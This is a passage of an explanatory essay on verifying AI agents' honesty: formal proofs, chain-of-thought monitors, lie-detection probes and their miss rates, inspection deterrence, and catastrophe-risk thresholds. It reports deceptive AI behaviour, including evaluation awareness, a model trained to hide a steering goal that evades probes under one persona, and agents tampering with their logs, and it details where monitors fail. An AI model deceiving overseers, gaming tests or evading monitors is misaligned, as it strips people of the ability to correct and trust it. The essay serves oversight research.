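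Outside evaluators have already struggled to assess models without more access. According to Ivanov, Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR, reviewing Anthropic's claim that the same model could not be hiding misaligned goals, rated its agreement "Uncertain". Access is improving somewhat. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement, announced in November 2026, for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception and related behaviour.

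Even with full access, testers have to find the right internal activity. A tool that suppresses the thought "this is a test" may not suppress a related one, such as "someone could check this later", and a system that responded to that second thought would still behave well during the test.

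## What verification can do in place of trust

Tests help a company judge how honest an agent is likely to be, but for some kinds of work the company can check the result instead. If the agent reports that it moved a customer database to a new server without losing anything, an engineer can compare the old and new records using a program the agent didn't write, and that comparison is equally reliable whether or not the agent is honest.

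A company can check the agent's output, the steps it took, or the model's internal state while it worked. Checks on the output tend to give the most conclusive results but reveal little about the agent's honesty. Checks on the internal state test honesty more directly, but so far they are much less reliable.

### Checking the product

Mathematics offers the clearest example. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*^3 multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that about *n*^2.81 operations are enough, and by 2024 other mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many mathematicians expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

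Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's manuscript is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers. But OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Another program, Comparator, checks that a finished proof establishes exactly the statement requested and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

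This means it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten other results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions. A separate program checks those proofs, so the model isn't auditing its own work.

A reader still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Maier read the short formal statement of the 9/4 theorem. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It does not allow division, although the manuscript's theorem does. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite number systems, so the difference is small, but the Lean proof alone does not establish the manuscript's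 full theorem.

A formal statement can also be true but empty. A claim about the size of every network of a certain kind holds automatically if no such network exists. The proof that no method can beat 9/4 relies on a claim about networks that test whether the items in a list are all different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean code for this claim and ran it through two separate checkers, since a bug in one would probably not affect the other. The audit also constructed networks of the required kind, which shows that the claim is not empty.

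People have checked other parts of the work in the traditional way. Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* covers the faster method, and Maier lists several mathematicians who reproduced or extended it. Formal checking is still worth the trouble. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error.

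### When checking costs as much as the work

Lean saves effort because reading a short statement is far easier than following a 111-page argument. Much of the work that companies want to hand over to AI can't be checked so easily. If an agent lists the security flaws in a program, an engineer can confirm fairly quickly that each one is real, but she would have to search the program herself to confirm that the agent left none out.

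AISI includes AI safety research among the high-stakes settings where agents may work, and this research is hard to check even when people do it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a lie detector that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detector caught 73.2%, which nobody could have learned from the reported figure alone.

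Cooney and colleagues also looked at seven families of models that researchers had trained to say false things. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and they found limited evidence that most of these models did. A lie detector that did not flag such a model's false statements may therefore have been right. Rerunning the original code would not reveal this problem, because the code could work even if the researchers were wrong about which statements were lies.

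If checking takes 80% as long as doing the work, a company that checks everything saves at most a fifth of its effort. It will be tempted to check only a sample, or to watch how the agent works.

### Watching conduct

A log that the agent cannot alter can show whether it ran the safety check, which files it changed and which outside computers it contacted. This is often enough to expose a false report. The log is less useful for finding out why the agent acted, because the same command can serve an innocent purpose or a hidden one.

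The chain of thought can help fill that gap. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour. In some, the researchers changed the model's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model then behaved differently. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. But they did very badly on one test of whether a model was reasoning about how to please the user.

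Asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped the monitor. The questions helped less when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI took this as a sign that models are not forthcoming in their answers. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor, so a company could improve oversight by using more computing time.

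These results describe the models of 2025. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, AISI concluded in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing methods largely worked but depended on features of current systems that were likely to erode. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anyone who relies on a monitor therefore has reason to retest it whenever the model changes.

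A monitor that is itself a language model also needs checking. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies. They want independent evaluators to test whether monitors cover every internal use and would detect a rogue agent. They treat the monitors' trustworthiness as a separate claim that also needs evidence.

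### Reading the model's internal state

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by studying its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A lie-detection probe is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is saying something it believes to be false.

To build one, researchers collect examples of honest and dishonest statements, run the model on them and record its activations. An algorithm then finds weights that separate the two groups. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the score is

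score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*,

where the *h*s are activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The researchers choose a threshold that honest text rarely exceeds, and the probe raises an alarm whenever the score is above it.

A probe can distinguish cases that look identical from the models' answers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one denial was true, and a monitor that read only the answers could not have told which. The paper's probe separated such cases with an AUROC of 99.5%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing gives 50%.

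Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 152,980 conversations, and their more elaborate designs read many words and several layers at once. The probes also did well on agents secretly carrying out a second task. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe for one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps an agent took after starting the hidden task than a language model monitoring the agent's actions did. But the probes are designed to detect statements the model believes to be false, so they may miss an agent that misleads with true statements.

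Their most worrying result came from a model they had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The training didn't change how the model behaved towards free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, which was no better than the false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who examined the model only as a free user would probably have cleared it.

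A probe may also be tracking something other than honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases designed to check for this. In one, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The test paired a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the correct answer. Each of the eight failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe that the researchers trained with these problems in mind passed all three.

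Lies that models learn in training seem harder to detect than lies they tell on instruction. Cooney and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better with a probe on seven of the same models and the Bird Labs model, with an AUROC above 90% on five of the eight. But a simpler measure, how strongly the model leaned towards admitting the lie when asked, did about as well as the probe on the median model.

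Probes are improving, and running one takes far less compute than running a second language model. But they do not yet support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" confidently enough for a high-stakes decision.

### What an alarm is worth

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified statements with an AUROC of 97.9%. The researchers tested it by replaying records of a Gemini model's work through another model and reading the second model's activations. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe missed 43% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it missed 81%.

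| Probe | False alarms | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, business customer | 2% | 6% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free user | 2% | 98% |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 1% | 27% |
| *AgentDecept* | 2% | 43% |
| *AgentDecept* | 1% | 81% |

The software company would also have to consider how rare lies are. Suppose its agent writes 100,000 reports a year, of which 100 are deliberately false, and the *AgentDecept* rates apply to each report. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe would flag 57 of the false reports and 1,998 of the honest ones, so about one alarm in 36 would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would halve the number of honest reports flagged, but the probe would then catch only 19 false ones, and about one alarm in 54 would be correct. Even with a probe that caught 94% of lies at a 2% false-alarm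 rate, only about one alarm in 22 would be correct.

The company therefore shouldn't treat an alarm as proof that the agent lied, but it can use alarms to decide where to look. With a 2% false alarm rate, its engineers could investigate 2,055 reports instead of 100,000 and still find more than half of the lies. That trade-off would be acceptable if each lie cost a few hundred dollars to put right, but not if any of the 43 missed lies could cause a catastrophe.

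### When inspection deters

Inspection might also discourage lying in the first place. Suppose the company inspects a share *p* of the agent's reports, chosen at random, and an inspection always exposes a lie. A lie that goes undetected brings the agent a gain *G*, a lie that the company detects costs it *C*, and honesty brings neither. The expected return from lying is then

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*,

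which is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If being caught costs nine times as much as a successful lie gains, inspecting slightly more than 10% of reports is enough. If the cost and the gain are equal, the company has to inspect more than half.

By this formula, catastrophic deception is the hardest kind to deter. A system that could permanently escape its overseers' control might have far more to gain from one successful lie than it could lose by being caught. If *G* were 999 times *C*, the company would have to inspect more than 99.9% of reports to deter lying. Imperfect inspections make deterrence harder. If an inspection exposes a lie only 57% of the time, even inspecting every report deters lying only when *C* is more than about three-quarters of *G*.

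It is also unclear whether an AI system has a *C* that it cares about. It doesn't need to care when it is trained by reward, because the developer can set *G* and *C* as scores. If an undetected lie scores +1 and a detected lie scores −9, training will tend to discourage the kinds of lies that graders catch more than 10% of the time and encourage the kinds they catch less often.

Once the system is in use, *C* has to come from aims that retraining or withdrawal would frustrate. Developers may not want the system to have such aims, because a system that behaves well to avoid retraining might also have a reason to resist it.

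Disqualification seems to have worked as a *C* for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, at least in that it affected what they did, but they responded by tampering with their logs. The formula assumes that the inspected party cannot change the chance of detection, which is a good reason to keep the records an inspector uses out of the agent's reach.

The argument fits developers better, because a developer that an inspector catches misreporting its safety checks can lose customers or have to pay damages.

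### "Trust but verify"

"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan often repeated in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. He used it again in December 1987, when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles. The treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites.

The proverb is better read as advice to verify what you can and to be careful about what you trust beyond that. Taken literally, it is odd, because complete verification would make trust unnecessary if, as O'Neill holds, people do not need trust where they have proof. But the treaty's inspectors could not look everywhere, so each government still had to judge the other's intentions.

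Even with a Lean proof, the reader still relies on the checking program and the computer that runs it, but neither has any motive to mislead. When a company uses one language model to monitor another, it may have replaced its trust in the agent with trust in a second system that could deceive it.

Verification covers only the questions that someone thought to ask. After an AI agent moves a company's customer records, an engineer can confirm that the records match, but the comparison won't reveal whether the agent noticed a security flaw during the move and didn't mention it. A company that gives an agent discretion is trusting it to bring up such things, and the more discretion the agent has, the less of its work the company can specify in advance and check.

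## Weighing the benefit of an AI system against the risk of catastrophe

However well the software company tests its agent and checks its work, some chance remains that the agent will deceive it disastrously. Whether that chance is low enough to accept depends on how much the company gains from an honest agent and how much it could lose to a deceptive one.

### The break-even rule

Let *B* be the benefit of using the agent for a year if it is honest, *L* the loss if it deceives disastrously, and *p* the probability that it does. A company that doesn't use the agent gets neither. The expected gain from using it is

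(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive only when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose an honest agent would save a company $1 million a year and a disastrous deception would cost it $10 billion. The company would break even on average if the chance of disaster were about 0.01% a year, so it should use the agent only if it thinks the chance is lower than that. When the loss is much larger than the benefit, making the loss ten times larger makes the highest acceptable probability about ten times smaller.

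| Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease must weigh the good that treatment does a sick patient against the harm it does a healthy one. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used these benefits and harms, along with the test's reliability and risks, to derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only in between, where the result could change the decision.

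A test of an AI agent can likewise be informative without helping with the decision. In the earlier example, a fairly good test lowered the chance that a system was deceptive from 10% to 2.2%. If every deceptive system would cause the disaster, 2.2% is still 220 times the company's limit. To use the agent at that level of risk, the company would have to restrict the agent's access until the worst possible loss was about 45 times the benefit, or $45 million.

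### When the loss is human extinction

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which might make everyone rich and healthy or kill everyone. They compare welfare rather than dollars, because money is worthless if everyone is dead. The result depends heavily on how they treat wealth, future people and delay.

Extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. Economists measure how quickly its value declines with the coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling.

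*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, estimates how much risk of death is worth accepting for greater wealth. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, this puts present welfare at 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7, so even infinite wealth would raise welfare by only a sixth. Someone offered infinite wealth in place of their present standard of living would break even at a one-in-seven chance of death. Jones's own limit is half of that, about 7%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the same gain. The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives.

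Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born afterward. Economic models usually account for this with a discount rate, the percentage by which welfare counts for less each year into the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a rate of 3% in its main example. The ideal decision-maker in that example would refuse a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction but accept certain extinction 196 years after AI takes control. The two limits agree because, at 3%, everything beyond 196 years carries only about 0.28% of the total weight.

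Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

### Limits from 0.001% to 97%

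In Jones's main model, a society decides once whether to adopt an AI that will either kill everyone immediately or raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a benevolent planner can raise growth from 1.75% to 30% by letting AI take over, but the AI's aims may conflict with human survival. Bostrom counts only the remaining years of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. They would lose 40 years in a catastrophe and gain 1,360 from success, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

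| Model | What success brings | Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth, death rate halved | 2 | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 2 | 0.001% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | None | 33% |
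| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | None | 97% |

Bostrom's limit is so high because his simplest model measures the benefit in years of life and gives the last of the 1,400 years the same weight as the first. By the same reasoning, a person should be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, but Bostrom observes that few people would accept such a bet. His more elaborate models give later years less weight. With a 3% discount rate, his formulas give a break-even probability of about 44%.

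Most of the gap between Jones's limits and those of Growiec and Prettner comes from another source, the value of a year of life in their models. With a coefficient of 2, Jones would accept a risk about 4,000 times as large, although he expects much slower growth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth some 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at Jones's figure for average consumption. Jones values it at six years of consumption. Using his value in their model, and changing nothing else, raises the limit from 0.001% to about 8% with a coefficient of 2, and from 0.28% to about 16% with their preferred coefficient of 1.5.

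Jones's value is easier to defend, because it comes from the figures that economists and governments use for the value of a life. But those figures concern individual deaths. As Jones acknowledges, his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and a model that counted it as worse would give lower limits on acceptable risk.

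Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from an AI that brings infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because a great many future people would live longer too. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis but says a full judgement would have to consider them.

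### Invented inputs

Jones describes the risk figures in a simpler version of his model as "completely made up". With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 and a 1% risk of extinction for each year of using AI, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the chance of extinction to one in three. With a 2% risk, the best choice is to stop at once, but nobody can estimate the danger of superintelligence well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

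Experts can be badly wrong even about technology they designed. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected six. Models that weigh AI's benefits against its risks can also contain errors. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, but later found an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is the better option under some assumptions.

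Jones says he is offering a way to see which assumptions matter, not an exact answer. This is a good defence of the model, but it doesn't justify quoting 4.9% as a safety limit. Rough inputs may also be enough when the answer isn't close. If the software company's limit is 0.01% and its best estimate of the risk is 1%, it could be wrong by a factor of ten about the benefit or the loss and still have reason to refuse. The answer is close for superintelligence. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites in later work, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both figures are above his limit of 4.9% and well below the 29% he would accept if AI halved the death rate.

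### Tiny probabilities and infinite stakes

If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and any possibility of catastrophe rules out using AI. Growiec and Prettner reach this result when they don't discount the future at all, because a future in which humanity never dies out then has infinite value. The break-even probability rises to 100% in Jones's model when the coefficient is 1 or less and AI brings infinite wealth, because the benefit is then infinite and any chance of survival justifies the gamble. Jones finds that unappealing and concentrates on higher coefficients, which put a ceiling on welfare.

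A ceiling on the benefit doesn't help with an infinite loss. A better reply is that refusing AI carries some risk of catastrophe too, for example from an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe without AI and *p* the total probability with it. Using AI is then better when

*p* < (*B* + *qL*)/(*B* + *L*).

With a loss *L* 10,000 times the benefit and a *q* of one in 1,000, the limit rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. As *L* grows indefinitely, the limit approaches *q* instead of zero. When the stakes are enormous, the decision therefore depends on whether AI raises or lowers the total chance of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner think AI raises it, because they consider the danger from an AI of doubtful alignment several orders of magnitude greater than the other risks it might reduce.

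### Who gains and who loses

The break-even rule adds up benefits and losses regardless of who gains or loses. Suppose a $100 million loss would bankrupt the software company, and other people would bear the rest of the $10 billion loss. Counting only its own gains and losses, the company breaks even at a probability of 1 in 101, about 100 times the break-even probability for everyone combined.

Decisions about superintelligence could have the same fault. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk than the few per cent that may be a rational gamble for humanity. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make the decision, and they think such people's public conduct suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

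People also differ in what they stand to gain. Jones notes that the poor have more reason than the rich to gamble on higher living standards. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours speed. This assumes the benefits would reach them, but he sets aside how countries and individuals would share the gains.

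A launch could raise average life expectancy and still be one that almost nobody would call acceptable. Bostrom allows that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would pass the model's test, because giving the other 3% another 1,400 years each makes an average of 42 years across everyone, more than the 40 expected without the launch.

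In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper's calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply conceded that the interests of existing people may not be the right standard on their own, but defended studying one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. That seems reasonable, provided nobody treats the 97% figure as a policy. The calculation also leaves out whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it, which matters for nuclear power and aviation as well.

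### Paying for safety and waiting for it

So far this section has treated the probability of catastrophe as fixed, but people can spend money to lower it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

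His baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and spending could remove up to half of that risk. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was very small or the spending did little good. These figures leave out future generations, and counting even one raises the best level of spending in the baseline case to 29.5% of GDP.

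Someone willing to gamble on AI may also be willing to spend a great deal on safety. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to do without AI, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. That loss is small compared with extinction because, at 30% growth, it sets people back only about seven years. The case for spending on safety therefore depends less on risk aversion than the case for refusing AI does, though it still requires that the spending works.

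Waiting is another way to lower the risk of a catastrophe, which can't be undone, and it keeps open the option of launching later. In the basic timing model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch, and waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The paper's tables then give a best delay of about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. If the work halves the risk every year, launch should wait until the risk is about 3%.

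Waiting does far less harm at the software company, since nobody dies if an engineer keeps approving commands by hand. If a year's delay costs $1 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, waiting is worth it whenever it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 10,000.

Bostrom would move quickly towards highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, because he assumes in his model that safety research will advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful actors, or become permanent. For these reasons, he doesn't think his analysis supports any particular policy by itself.

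In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the developer tests it repeatedly during the pause. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom assumes that the chance of failing each test equals the system's current risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four times out of five. But a deceptive system that recognised the tests could pass nearly all of them, so the policy would favour launching it early.

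## Risk limits from other hazards, and the consent of those exposed

Under the break-even rule, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. Regulators of other dangerous technologies also weigh costs against benefits, but many set limits on how often a disaster may happen, and some of these limits apply however large the benefit. The limits use different units, and some are only goals.

### Aircraft and reactors

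The smallest risk limit comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Under this guidance, a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill multiple people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less.

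The figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one accident per ten million flight-hours for all such faults together. They then assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of that limit.

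One in a billion is therefore less strict than it sounds. If 10,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, and each had 100 possible catastrophic failures exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about three of these failures a year. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA requires more than a calculation showing that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely. Manufacturers must also assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however small the chance, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. For some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of the calculation, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the probabilities.

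The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. According to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of sudden accidental death. The same ratio applies to deaths from cancer. A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1990 the commission also endorsed a benchmark of less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. If 400 reactors were exactly at that level, core damage would occur at one of them about every 25 years on average.

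The commission decided against using these numbers as licensing standards because the estimates were too uncertain. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives national figures for core damage that range from one in 10,000 to one in a million per reactor-year. Some countries' figures are binding limits and others are objectives, and the regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number.

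### Workplaces, dams and accidents that kill many people

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands, set out in its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefit, other than in exceptional cases. This band starts at a yearly chance of death of about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Risks below one in a million a year are broadly acceptable. HSE has since archived the document, but it is republishing the framework and does not intend to change its principles.

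Risks between those levels are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, a condition known as ALARP. Whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so a factory could not refuse an improvement expected to prevent one death merely because it cost £1.1 million.

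In practice, ALARP matters more than the upper limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, construction workers' annual risk of dying at work was about one in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

Limits on an individual's risk don't distinguish between 1,000 separate deaths and one accident that kills 1,000 people. Dam engineers address this by charting the yearly probability of a failure against the number of people it would kill, with a line marking the limit. On the sloping part of the line used by the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages many federal dams, the permitted probability falls as deaths rise. If it falls in exact proportion, the expected number of deaths per year stays the same, so a yearly limit of one in 10,000 for a failure that kills ten people becomes one in a million for a failure that kills 1,000.

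The Dutch rule for nuclear accidents is stricter. For an accident that kills *n* people, where *n* is more than ten, the yearly limit is

1 ÷ (1,000 × *n*²),

so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

| Hazard | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | One type of catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US reactor | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
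| US reactor | Large radioactive release | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| British workplace | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| British industry | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British industrial site | Accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| British nuclear site | Accident that kills 100 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch reactor | Accident that kills 100 | 1 in 10 million per year |

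The British and Dutch nuclear rules for accidents that kill 100 people differ by a factor of 100, although British regulators also have a more ambitious objective that matches the Dutch figure. So engineering alone doesn't determine the limit, even for a familiar hazard.

### Compton's three in a million

None of these limits was written for an accident that could kill everyone. The best-known attempt to set such a limit comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl S. Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. In her account, Compton said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth were more than about three in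 a million, but calculation put it slightly lower and the work continued. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at Compton's limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

The story rests on one person's memory of a conversation, published 14 years after the first bomb test. AI Impacts infers that Compton probably did set the limit, because he lived until 1962 and never disputed the story, but people leave inaccurate stories uncorrected for many reasons. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and called ignition "simply impossible". This contradicts what Buck wrote about the calculation, but Compton might still have named a limit that the physics made irrelevant. The figure is some evidence of what one scientist would have accepted, but not of an agreed policy.

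Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the planet. One group calculated that the chance was at most two in 100 million and called this bound "safe and stringent". Another group first described its own bounds as comfortable, but removed the remark from the final paper and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that two in 100 million could still mean 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit, based on existing radiation limits, of one in 10^15 a year, or one in 10^22 if future generations count.

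### What carries over to AI

HSE's limit for one person's risk is the easiest to apply to an AI catastrophe, because extinction would kill each individual too. The limit for a member of the public is one in 10,000 a year, or about 0.1% over a decade. In one version of Jones's model, a 4.9% chance of extinction is worth accepting in return for faster growth. Even spread over ten years, that risk is about 49 times HSE's limit, without giving any extra weight to everyone dying at once.

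A defender of the gamble could reply that AI might save more lives than it puts at risk. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. But electricity's risk to each person is only about one in a million a year, so the example doesn't show that saving lives would excuse a risk in the top band.

Limits for accidents with many deaths are harder to extend. If HSE's limit for 50 deaths fell in proportion to the number killed, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one in 800 billion a year. The Dutch formula would give about one in 6 × 10^22. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam, and no test could show that an AI system met either figure.

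Any limit for AI would also need a suitable unit. A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion actions would allow a system that took a billion actions a day to fail catastrophically once a day on average.

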